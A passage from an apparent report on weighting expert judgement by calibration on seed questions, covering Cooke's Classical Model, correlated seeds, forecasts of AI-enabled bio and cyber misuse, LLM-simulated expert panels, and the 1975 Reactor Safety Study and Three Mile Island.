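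Colson and Cooke then applied the same code, with some errors corrected, to their 33 newer studies. They set the weights with 80 percent of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Averaging over all sizes of split gave a weaker result in the same direction, with performance weights doing better in 23 studies (p = 0.018).

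The advantage was modest. The product of the calibration and information scores was on average 1.44 times as high with performance weights as with equal weights, compared with 3.36 times when the same seed questions were used to set and test the weights. The information score was about twice as high, but the calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Performance weights therefore scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower, though slightly less well calibrated. Colson and Cooke consider the loss of calibration small, since the experts' own scores differ by factors of thousands. A regulator who relies on the top of a range as an upper bound might reasonably be less willing to accept it.

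Two of the 33 studies were about subjects close to misuse. In one, 12 experts estimated how people respond to different doses of biological agents that terrorists might use. In the other, seven experts answered questions about terrorism. On held-back seeds, the performance-weighted score was 2.0 times the equal-weight score in the first study and 1.3 times in the second. Across all the studies, this ratio was lowest, at 0.44, in one on the effectiveness of surgical procedures. It averaged 1.54 in panels with at least one well-calibrated expert and 1.14 in the others.

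The strongest results come from Cooke and his colleagues, although Eggstaff's team was separate and Colson and Cooke checked its code against the standard software. Cooke also found problems in critics' work: he could not match six of Lin and Cheng's original 28 studies to his database, and the code used by Flandoli and colleagues set the cut-off incorrectly. These problems make some of the unfavourable results less reliable, but the field would benefit from a test by people with no stake in the method.

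Discussion is another alternative to Cooke's weights. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, compared Cooke's weights, equal weights and SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, for combining the opinions of experts planning a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. In SHELF, experts answer separately and then discuss their answers. A facilitator then asks them to agree on what a rational, impartial observer would believe after hearing the discussion. SHELF did best, and all three methods did better than the individual experts. The study covered a single panel, so it doesn't show that discussion usually beats Cooke's weights.

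### Does the score reward honest answers?

A proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score often used for rain forecasts, gives forecasters their best expected score only if they report what they believe. Clemen asked whether Cooke's weights give experts an incentive to report honestly on each question, and critics have since objected that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule.

An expert who knows nothing could in principle get a perfect calibration score on 20 questions. On nine of them, she would give an absurdly low 5 percent quantile and an absurdly high median, so that the truth fell in between. On another nine, she would give an absurdly low median and an absurdly high 95 percent quantile. On the last two, she would set all her numbers too high for one and too low for the other. The truth would then fall in her four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times. Her information score would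 not necessarily be low, because it is higher when her numbers are close together, whether or not they are near the truth.

Cooke replied that the rule is proper in a different sense. He proved that, with many questions and a cut-off, experts get the best expected score only if their stated probabilities match how often they believe the true values will fall in each bin overall. The expert in the example meets this condition because she expects counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1, even though none of her answers is honest. The proof therefore does not resolve Clemen's question about individual answers. It is also a long-run result, while most panels answer about ten seed questions. In practice, an analyst who interviews the experts and records their reasons would notice absurd answers, so subtler adjustments are probably the greater danger.

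Cooke and Colson also object to the alternative of adding up a proper score for each question. An expert who gives a coin a 50 percent chance of heads on every toss gets the same total whether it lands heads 50 times or 100 times out of 100, so the total can't be used to detect that her probabilities were wrong in the second case. This is a fair objection when testing one expert, but it matters less when comparing several. If the coin landed heads every time, an expert who had said 90 percent would have a much better Brier score than the one who said 50.

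The cut-off has a weaker theoretical basis than the rest of the method. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, recalled that after working out the theory "we did not really know what to do with the significance level". The theory requires a cut-off but does not determine its value, so analysts choose the value that makes the pooled distribution score best on the seeds. That choice may fit the seeds too closely. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, found in simulations that performance weights without a cut-off reduced the average error on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights, while performance weights with the optimized cut-off gained little or nothing.

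### Choosing the seeds

An analyst chooses the seeds, and the choice can change the weights. In the worked example, removing one question whose true answer fell below the overconfident expert's range would raise his score from about 0.001 to 0.003. Colson and Cooke report that removing one seed can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more. In a study of how radioactive material spreads in the air, the five experts' weights shifted noticeably as each of the 23 seeds was removed in turn.

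Someone who wanted a low estimate of harm could pick seeds that favoured the experts who give low estimates. If the analyst publishes the seeds and the answers, an outsider can check for this by removing each seed in turn and recalculating the weights. If the pooled estimate changes little, the choice of seeds matters less.

More seeds make the scores more reliable, but they take up the experts' time. Clemen suggested that the method probably needs more than ten. Bolger and Rowe, whom Williams and colleagues cite, calculated that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would require 1,546 judgements. Calleo simulated experts whose ranges were 65 percent as wide as they should have been, which means their 90 percent ranges would contain the truth only about 71 percent of the time. With 30 unrelated seeds, a more realistic number, the test gave 65 percent of these experts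 a score below 0.05, so about a third would pass.

However, small panels can benefit from weighting, since the method only has to identify the better experts well enough to improve on a simple average. Colson and Cooke found no correlation between the number of seeds and the advantage of performance weights on held-back questions. Their studies each had 7 to 17 seeds, so they provide no evidence about larger numbers.

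### From seeds to target questions

An expert could do well on the seed questions and badly on the target question. Tests on held-back seeds don't rule this out, because they check only whether skill on some seeds carries over to other seeds. Skill on the target question can't be checked the same way, because its true answer usually stays unknown.

Some evidence suggests that experts' skill depends on the subject. Cooke, Mendel and Thijs (1988) found in *Calibration and information in expert resolution* that experts' scores on general-knowledge questions did not predict their scores on questions from their own field. Experienced and inexperienced experts did about equally well outside their field, but the experienced ones did much better within it. Seed questions should therefore come from the same field as the target question, and preferably involve the same kind of quantity.

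Williams and colleagues describe two distinctions that can help an analyst choose seed questions. A question can come from the experts' own field (a domain question) or only be related to it (an adjacent question). It can also concern a quantity that nobody has observed yet (a prediction) or the past (a retrodiction). Domain questions and predictions are preferable but harder to find. For a study of steel, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, give the example of asking what share of US pig iron Indiana consumes, a domain question that official statistics can settle. An equally close match is hard to find when the target is an attack that has never happened, as in many AI misuse estimates.

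The scores also provide almost no evidence about whether an expert can judge a one-in-a-thousand chance, because with 20 seed questions, only about one true value should fall above a well-calibrated expert's 95 percent quantile. This matters because rare, very damaging events can account for most of the expected harm. Analysts can only score experts on quantities that someone eventually measures, which excludes the yearly chance of an epidemic.

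The test is still useful, because an expert whose ranges miss nearly half the true values on familiar questions is unlikely to give well-calibrated ranges on unfamiliar ones. Poor results on the seed questions are probably stronger evidence against an expert's answer to the target question than good results are for it.

### When the seeds are related

The calibration score formula assumes that the seeds are independent. Calleo's October 2026 paper shows that if they are not, the method can give very low scores to perfectly calibrated experts.

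Suppose the seeds are the numbers of terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year. If there were an unexpected worldwide surge, the true numbers could be above a good expert's ranges in most of the regions. The formula would count these as separate mistakes, although they all came from her not foreseeing the surge. Her ranges would contain the truth as often as she claimed over many years with different surprises, but the seeds cover only one year.

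In Calleo's simulations all the experts were perfectly calibrated, so a fair test should have given about 5 percent of them a score below 0.05. With strongly related seeds, the usual formula gave up to 68 percent of them a score that low. Adding more related seeds made the problem worse, because it increased the apparent evidence against an expert much faster than the real evidence. In one setting the share rose from 10 percent with 10 seeds to 26 percent with 30 and 62 percent with 100.

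Calleo's correction is based on the effective number of seeds, which is the number of independent seeds that would carry the same information. If $N$ is the actual number and $\delta$ measures how closely the seeds are related, then

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{\delta},\qquad C_{\text{corrected}}=P\left(\chi^2_3\ge\frac{T}{\delta}\right)$$

In the worked example, if the 20 seeds were only as informative as ten, the overconfident expert's $T$ would fall from 16.4 to 8.2 and his score would rise from about 0.001 to 0.04. The careful expert's score would rise only from 0.97 to 0.99. Without a cut-off, the overconfident expert's weight would rise from 0.4 percent to 14 percent, and the pooled chance of more than 250 burglaries would fall from 27 to 24 percent.

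This formula is a first approximation, and Calleo offers more exact versions that use simulation. The standard software already lets analysts reduce the effective number of seeds, but it has given them no principled way to choose the size of the reduction. Cooke's guidance discourages using the setting to steer results.

Related seeds also limit what an analyst can gain by asking more questions. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least $\rho$, the effective number stays below about $3.7/\rho$ however many seeds there are. With a correlation of 0.25, a thousand seeds would carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

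Calleo reanalysed three real panels to see how much this matters. Their seeds measured similar quantities in different regions and periods. He treated two seeds as more closely related if they shared a region, a period or a type of quantity, and estimated the strength of the relationship from the experts' answers. For each panel, the table includes the score of the expert on whom its conclusions most depended.

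| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Effective seeds | Effective seeds under other assumptions | Usual score of key expert | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | 15 | 21 | 11 | 8 to 15 | below 0.001 | 0.047 |
| Terrorism and conflict | 8 | 18 | 13 | 10 to 15 | 0.015 | 0.079 |
| Oil and economic growth | 6 | 20 | 11 | 8 to 14 | 0.011 | 0.107 |

The key expert in the political violence panel had a $T$ of 16.3, almost the same as the overconfident expert's in the worked example. So halving the effective number of seeds is a realistic correction for some panels.

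The corrected scores are uncertain because a single set of true values cannot show why the experts missed together. If they all underestimated terrorism in 2016, they might have been biased, or the surge might have been impossible to foresee. Calleo also had to limit how far apart two seed questions could be and still affect each other, and the result depends on that limit. The terrorism expert's corrected score ranged from 0.017 to 0.145 under different assumptions. The overall verdicts were more stable, since most experts in all three panels still had very low scores after the correction.

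Before Calleo's paper appeared, Cooke had described independence as something the person commissioning the study wants, not as an assumption about the experts' beliefs. An expert who discovers during the test that her ranges are too narrow, and widens them, is learning from the seed questions, and the commissioner would prefer experts who don't need to. That is a reasonable demand, but it doesn't deal with the surge in terrorism, where the good expert would still get a low score even though each of her ranges was right given what anyone could have known beforehand.

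Calleo also recalculated the scores in 45 published studies with 453 experts. On the usual formula, 75 percent of the experts scored below 0.05. If each study's seeds carried only half their apparent information, the share would be 53 percent. He did not estimate how closely related the seeds were in most of these studies, so the 53 percent illustrates how sensitive the scores are to this assumption and is not a corrected estimate. Most experts would still have scored badly, but some of the evidence that experts are poorly calibrated may reflect how analysts chose the seeds.

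In the simulations, pooled forecasts based on the corrected weights did about as well as those based on the usual weights, or slightly worse. The usual formula scored everyone too low, but it lowered the scores of badly calibrated experts the most, so better-calibrated experts still got more weight. The correction matters more when someone treats the score as evidence about a particular expert, or uses a fixed threshold to decide whose opinion counts.

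Calleo recommends that analysts record the region, period and type of quantity for every seed and report the effective number of seeds alongside the actual number. He also points out that if an analyst splits related seeds at random to test on held-back ones, both parts contain the same surprise, so experts who happened to anticipate it do well on both. Colson and Cooke's splits did not keep related seeds together, so their 26 wins out of 33 may be somewhat too favourable to performance weights.

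## How well tested are the expert panels used for AI misuse?

Cooke's method needs seed questions, and most expert panels on AI misuse have not included any. But several of these panels made predictions that events have since settled, so we can check how accurate those predictions were.

### The virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and the median specialist's estimate was 0.3 percent. The institute then asked how the estimate would change if language models gained each of thirteen abilities by early 2026. If models matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology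 Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, the median specialist put the risk at 1.5 percent.

The panel also estimated something close to residual risk. The median specialist put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and at 0.4 percent if safeguards were also in place. By these estimates, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. They included protections against jailbreaking, but also a law requiring companies that make custom DNA to screen their customers and orders, so a developer can't credit the whole reduction to its own safeguards.

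Most of the specialists expected AI to reach these capabilities between 2030 and 2040. According to the abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to reach the virology test capability after 2030. In April 2025, months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team on that test. If the date had been a seed question, most of the panel would have been wrong by at least five years.

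Taken at face value, the panel's own answers now imply a higher risk. Someone who gives 0.3 percent overall and 1.5 percent if AI passes the test must think there is at most a 20 percent chance that it will pass, because 0.2 × 1.5 is already 0.3. Once AI has passed, her estimate should be 1.5 percent. (The medians for the two questions may come from different people, so this is exact only for an individual.)

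But a specialist could also respond by changing her mind about the test. When she said 1.5 percent, she was probably imagining an AI system that could pass a test she considered very hard and do many other things as well. If a 2025 model passes, she might conclude that the test was easier than she thought and that passing it is weaker evidence of danger. Forecasters may have reacted this way. Later in 2025 the institute asked 77 forecasters nearly the same question about 2028, and their median was again 0.3 percent, although AI had passed the test by then. Some of them may not have known this.

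The wrong date is weak evidence about whether 0.3 percent was a good estimate, because predicting how fast AI improves on written tests is a different skill from judging how many people would try to start an epidemic. Nearly everyone also got the date wrong for the same reason, so their errors should count as roughly one mistake, not dozens.

### Predicting the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues gave the 77 forecasters a proper seed question by asking them to predict the results of the 2025 laboratory trial of novices before publication. The panel consisted of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity specialists and 17 virologists.

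| Median forecast of novices completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The 2025 biorisk panel had instead underestimated AI's progress on a written test, so raising or lowering all of such panels' estimates would not correct them.

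The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but did worst. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although the ranking held in more than three-quarters of random resamplings of the forecasters. The virologists may have done worst because they have forgotten how hard the work is for beginners, but the survey doesn't test this.

Parry and colleagues also came closest to checking misuse forecasts against known answers. They scored the forecasters on 12 questions the trial had answered and identified the most accurate fifth, made up of ten superforecasters and five biosecurity specialists. This group's median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028 was 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the whole panel. That difference is small compared with the disagreement within the panel, where the middle half of the estimates ranged 200-fold, from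 0.005 to 1 percent.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters returned for a second survey after learning the results. Thirty left their estimate of the outbreak risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Leaving the estimate unchanged was defensible, even though the result had surprised most of the panel. The question covered accidental releases from laboratories as well as deliberate ones, so part of the 0.3 percent has nothing to do with novices or misuse. The forecasters also seem to have seen laboratory skill as only one of the obstacles to an attack. When they imagined a trial in which 50 percent of novices succeeded instead of 5 percent, their median estimate rose only about fourfold, to 1.3 percent.

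### Does near-term accuracy predict judgement about catastrophes?

If people who are accurate about the near future were also better judges of rare disasters, an analyst could give their estimates more weight. The best available test of this is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their accuracy on the 38 questions settled so far with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

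This doesn't show that skill fails to carry over, because 38 questions are too few to measure skill well. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) used simulations to show that even 100 questions cannot reliably separate accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Suppose every question is about a fair coin, and one forecaster always says 50 percent while another is always ten points off. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster would still beat the first about 14 percent of the time over 100 questions and 31 percent over 38. If the accuracy scores are mostly luck, they would correlate little with anything, even if skilled forecasters had better views on catastrophe.

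Scores also depend on the type of question. Individual forecasters in the tournament did not beat a simple forecast of no change, or one that extended current trends. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. So a high score partly reflects a willingness to predict that nothing unusual will happen. Someone who makes that prediction every year will be right almost every time, even if the risk of catastrophe is substantial.

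Specialists did better than superforecasters on the questions about AI progress. Specialists had given a probability of 8.6 percent, and superforecasters 2.3 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Across four such questions, the average probability was 24.6 percent for specialists and 9.7 percent for superforecasters. Superforecasters did better on the laboratory trial, so an analyst who weighted forecasters by their record would favour one group or the other depending on which questions she counted.

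Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that superforecasters in the same tournament generally gave lower risks of biological catastrophe than specialists did. The exception was natural pathogens, where the medians were 1 percent and 0.85 percent. The groups may have agreed there because history provides some evidence about natural pandemics and almost none about engineered ones. Their overall accuracy was nearly identical, so it can't show which group to believe about engineered pandemics.

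*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites research showing that weighting forecasters by their track record can substantially improve accuracy on questions that resolve soon, but describes extending this to long-range questions as an open problem. Combining forecasts also helps. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. This is a good reason to prefer a panel to a single expert, though this evidence also comes from near-term questions.

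### Agreement among cyber experts

Panels on cyber attacks have been smaller. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a SaferAI pilot that invited 20 experts, of whom seven answered every question. The experts estimated the chance that a criminal group would succeed in creating and deploying malware, starting from 25 percent without AI. They put it at 30 to 35 percent with the models of the time and at 40 to 65 percent with a model that could solve the hardest benchmark tasks. The team discarded two experts' answers after learning that those experts had misread the question.

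In the later study of ransomware against small firms, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine of the 43 experts approached took part. The workload may explain some of the refusals, since each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. Between rounds, the experts discussed their answers in a session moderated by superforecasters. If those who took part were more worried about AI than those who declined, the estimates would be too high, and there is no way to tell from the study whether this happened.

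The team had no true answers to compare with the estimates, so it checked whether each expert was less sure, and so gave wider ranges, when her best guesses were further from the group average. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts and averaged 0.38, so some experts were about as confident when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed with it.

This measures how experts respond to disagreement, not whether they are right. Suppose eight experts estimate that about 100 gangs carry out a certain kind of attack, and a ninth is confident that it is about 300. The ninth will look overconfident, but if the true number is 310, only her estimate is close. The team acknowledges that all its experts might be far from the truth, and it gave them equal weight in the simulation.

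Discussion can also produce agreement without adding much information. In the laboratory trial survey, forecasters gave a much narrower range of risk estimates the second time, but they had by then seen both the results and each other's forecasts, so the two effects can't be separated. In SaferAI's ransomware panel, the spread between experts fell by about a quarter from the first round to the second, although the only new information they had was each other's reasoning. That may have corrected some misunderstandings, but it may also have led experts with good private reasons for their estimates to move toward the group. The protocol SaferAI followed is meant to reduce this danger by using discussion to clear up ambiguity and share evidence, not to reach consensus.

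Some errors can be found without seed questions. One expert's estimate for attacks with AI was a third of the figure for attacks without it, and another gave the same answer however capable the AI was. Seed questions would show whether these experts also made errors that can't be seen from their answers alone.

### Panels simulated by language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, so SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for most of its scenarios. For probabilities, such as the chance that an attacker gets into a network, the model's estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average and always within 15 percent. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, they were up to 70 percent lower.

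The risk model multiplies its factors, so if two of them are each 70 percent too low, the total is too low by a factor of eleven. This compounding probably explains why the human and simulated totals sometimes differed more than tenfold.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels against known answers, much as seed questions do. They took three sets of hacking tasks on which researchers had already scored various AI systems. They gave the panel descriptions of the systems and all but one of the scores, and asked it to predict the missing one. With two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was between 0.91 and 0.98. The average error was about 5 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

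These are good results, but the test is easier than estimating misuse. The panel could fill in the missing score by comparing the hidden system with similar ones, and most of its accuracy came from knowing the systems' names. When Lorenz and Fritz concealed the names of both the systems and the tasks, the correlation became negative on two of the three sets. On one set, the largest error came when the hidden system was better than any the panel had been shown, and estimates of AI misuse often concern systems better than any seen so far.

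The panelists' ranges were worse than their central estimates. Their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time, depending on the set of tasks. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading these ranges as calibrated intervals. An analyst who used such ranges in a simulation would get a total that looked more certain than it was.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies of human experts with simulated ones. In SaferAI's pilot, two groups of human experts who worked from the same materials gave answers that differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1's answers were only 5 points from the first group's. So matching a human panel is a fairly weak test, at least when the panel is this small. As in SaferAI's own comparison, the simulated experts mostly matched the humans on probabilities and diverged on counts. But on the ransomware scenario where Claude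 Sonnet 4.5 had given lower counts than the humans, Claude Opus 4.1 gave higher ones for the more capable AI systems, so the choice of model can evidently raise or lower an estimate.

Simulated experts are also less independent than they look. In the first round, different personas played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the same persona played by different models differed by 4.8. After a mediator model shared a summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement is little reason for confidence. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the disagreement between different models instead.

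An advantage of simulated panels is that an analyst can find out what went wrong and ask again. Both simulated panels gave oddly low estimates of the ransom from a successful attack. Their written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the typical payment by 30 percent, the share of victims who pay, when the question was only about the payment. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6 percent of the human median. A similar misunderstanding occurred in SaferAI's human pilot, and the team had to discard the answers.

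### Probabilities that fall due in 2030

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 with a much larger panel, made up of 272 experts. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The average estimate was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyber attacks, it was 21 percent if organisations and governments took no further measures against AI risks, and 12 percent if they made practical, cost-effective efforts.

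These probabilities have a deadline, so it should be possible to score them, though Saeri and colleagues describe them as summaries of belief and not as calibrated frequencies. Scoring them will be difficult, partly because the definition of a catastrophe includes harms such as the collapse of democracy, which people could dispute indefinitely. Even the financial threshold is unclear. Anterola and colleagues adopted an estimate that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, so someone who blamed AI for a fifth of one year's losses could say the catastrophe had already happened, while someone else could insist on a single attack that cost $100 billion.

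The scenarios are also vague. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of practical efforts brief so that experts would not fix on particular numbers, and they accept that experts may have imagined different policies. Governments will probably have taken some action by 2030, and people will disagree about whether it was enough for the 12 percent forecast to be the one that should be scored.

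Suppose everyone agreed in 2030 that no catastrophe from weapons or cyber attacks had occurred. That outcome would have a 79 percent chance if the panel's 21 percent was right and a 99 percent chance if the true figure was 1 percent. The likelihood ratio is 1.25, which would be only weak evidence against the panel's estimate. The 24 risks together might provide a stronger test. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance that none of them led to a catastrophe would be at most 15 percent. But if they tended to happen together, that chance could be as high as 79 percent. Saeri and colleagues expect the outcomes to be correlated and did not ask the experts for a joint estimate, so nobody will know how surprising five years without a catastrophe should be.

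The figures from Saeri's panel can already be compared with another panel's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a survey from May and June 2026 about events in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Both the experts and the superforecasters gave such an event no more than about a one-in-four chance by 2031. Yet Saeri's panel gave a similar probability to a far worse outcome from only one kind of risk. The broader definition of harm in Saeri's study may explain some of the gap, as may the use of averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. Still, the two panels probably can't both be well calibrated.

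### Seed questions that could be asked now

None of these panels weighted its experts by Cooke's method, and no published study of AI misuse appears to have done so. Lorenz and Fritz used Cooke's way of pooling distributions, but with equal weights and only for a study of sea-level rise. Cooke's method has been applied to terrorism and to the effects of biological agents, so the subject of AI misuse does not rule it out.

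Questions that resemble the target and will soon have answers are hard to find. One solution, as in the laboratory trial, is to question the experts while a study is under way and wait a few months for the results. Analysts could do the same for most factors in a risk model.

| Factor | Possible seed question | When the answer is known |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | How many people will US prosecutors charge with making or possessing ricin next year? | After a year |
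| Persistence | What share of volunteers in the next long laboratory trial will attend nearly every session? | When the trial ends |
| Chance of success | How many novices in that trial will complete the main tasks without AI? | When the trial ends |
| Safeguards | How many hours will outside testers need to find a universal jailbreak for a developer's next model? | When the developer publishes its tests |
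| Damage | What losses from cyber-enabled crime will the FBI report for 2026? | Probably in 2027 |

Experts have already forecast the last of these for the institute. Reported losses were nearly $21 billion in 2025, and the median expert predicted $25 billion for 2026 if AI progress is slow through 2030 and $31 billion if it is rapid. Such forecasts are useful as seeds if the experts also give 5 and 95 percent quantiles. Reported losses depend on how many victims come forward, so the experts should predict the FBI's figure, not the true amount of crime.

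Forecasting questions have to be worded exactly. The institute's 2026 survey also asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The institute ruled that this did not count, because the question was about initial release and the models had already been released. People may think the question should have been broader, but the criterion was set before the suspension.

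Few of the seed questions should depend on how fast AI improves, because otherwise a single surprise like the virology result would distort the scores. Each expert would have to answer perhaps 20 questions on top of the 50 estimates they already give. That is a lot to ask, but a team could drop some of the target questions that have little effect on the total.

Twenty seed questions would still not show whether an expert can tell a risk of 0.3 percent from one of 1.5 percent. That would take hundreds of questions about unlikely events, such as particular kinds of laboratory accident, power failure or terrorist attack. If experts gave each of 500 such events a 1 percent chance, about five should happen. If only one or none did, the experts would probably be overstating small risks, because a result that low would have about a 4 percent chance if their estimates were right. This test works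 only if the events are unrelated, which is difficult to arrange because a single war could cause dozens of them.

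## How have such estimates fared in nuclear safety, counter-terrorism and banking?

Panels on AI misuse have only a few years of forecasts to check. Nuclear engineers, security officials and bankers have estimated the risk of rare disasters for much longer, so there is more evidence about how their estimates go wrong and who notices the errors.

### The first estimate of a reactor accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first full calculation of how likely the country's commercial reactors were to have a serious accident. About 60 people worked on it for three years, led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

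Earlier attempts to estimate the probability of a nuclear accident had gone badly. Bartel (2016) writes in *WASH-1400*, a history of the study, that in the 1950s some experts refused to give a probability because doing so would encourage the belief that it could be known. In 1965 a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic accident between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-16}$ a year. The government never published the report that these figures were meant to improve.

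Rasmussen's team used event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one safety system and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Pumps and valves fail often enough to have records, so the team could estimate the chance of an accident that had never happened. For instance, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, the core melts once in 100,000 reactor-years.

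The team added up all the accident sequences they had found and estimated the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, which they thought might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. They admitted they could not prove they had considered every accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would change the total much. In the summary for the public, they wrote that an accident at any of 100 reactors was about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteor was.

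American reactors of this type had by then run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt. By the rule of three, that record excluded only rates above 1.5 percent a year, 300 times the team's estimate. Nearly all of the support for the estimate therefore came from the team's calculation.

### What the reviewers found

After a congressman complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the study, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed event trees and fault trees. But they couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, and were certain that its error bounds were "greatly understated".

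One reason was common-cause failure, in which a single event, such as a fire or a badly done repair, disables several safety systems at once. Multiplying the systems' separate chances of failure then makes an accident look far too unlikely, as it does with the linked steps of an attack. Rasmussen's team allowed for common causes, but mainly in the sequences they had already picked out as important, so they could miss one that made another sequence likely.

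Their treatment of reactors that fail to shut down in an emergency was worse. They estimated the chance of a common-cause failure by taking the geometric mean of an upper and a lower bound that were very far apart. With bounds of one in 100 and one in 100 million, for example, the geometric mean is one in 100,000. If the lower bound has nothing to do with the real mechanism, as Lewis and colleagues believed, the true chance could be near the upper bound and the estimate a thousand times too low. NRC staff later replaced this calculation with one based on a real defect. At a reactor in Germany, inspectors had found that all the new relays in the shutdown circuit could stick because their plastic coating had not cured properly.

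The way event trees treated human behaviour could have made the estimate too high or too low. In 1975 a fire that began with a worker's mistake damaged safety systems at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the staff saved the reactor by improvising. Event trees gave little credit for improvisation, which made the estimate too high. They might also have left out mistakes with serious consequences, which would make it too low. Lewis and colleagues saw no easy way to weigh these two errors against each other.

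The reviewers also looked into how the team had worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, had found memos in which a team member set out two ways to study quality control at reactors, one of which was to collect only evidence that it was adequate. The team member recommended the other, honest approach, and the reviewers rejected the charge of dishonesty, although one of them dissociated himself from that part of the report. They still found it hard to understand how the team could have considered the first approach. Rerunning the calculation could not have revealed that the team had considered it.

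In January 1979 the NRC (1979) announced that it no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use the study to compare one design or accident sequence with another, but not as the main basis for any decision. This distinction seems right, because an error that affects every sequence equally would not change their ranking.

The industry disputed parts of the review. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* estimated that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bounds 13 times too narrow. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper comparing the study's predictions with experience, reports that the Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's research body, had concluded that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly". So even those who thought reactors were safer than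 Rasmussen's team had calculated tended to agree that the team had understated its uncertainty.

### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after the NRC's announcement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. After a pump failed, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and stuck open, but the operators believed from their instruments that it had closed. Cooling water escaped for hours. The operators shut down the main coolant pumps, and the fuel began to melt. Little radiation reached the public.

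Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed far more to the risk than engineers had assumed. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. In 1977 the same kind of valve that later stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency cooling water, but they noticed the open valve in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged his colleagues to send operators clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island.

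The analysis and the record of near misses had both pointed to the right problem before the accident, but neither prevented it. The study did the most good where it identified a specific part that someone could replace. When it showed that a weakness in certain check valves was the largest contributor to core melts in one type of reactor, engineers fixed the valves.

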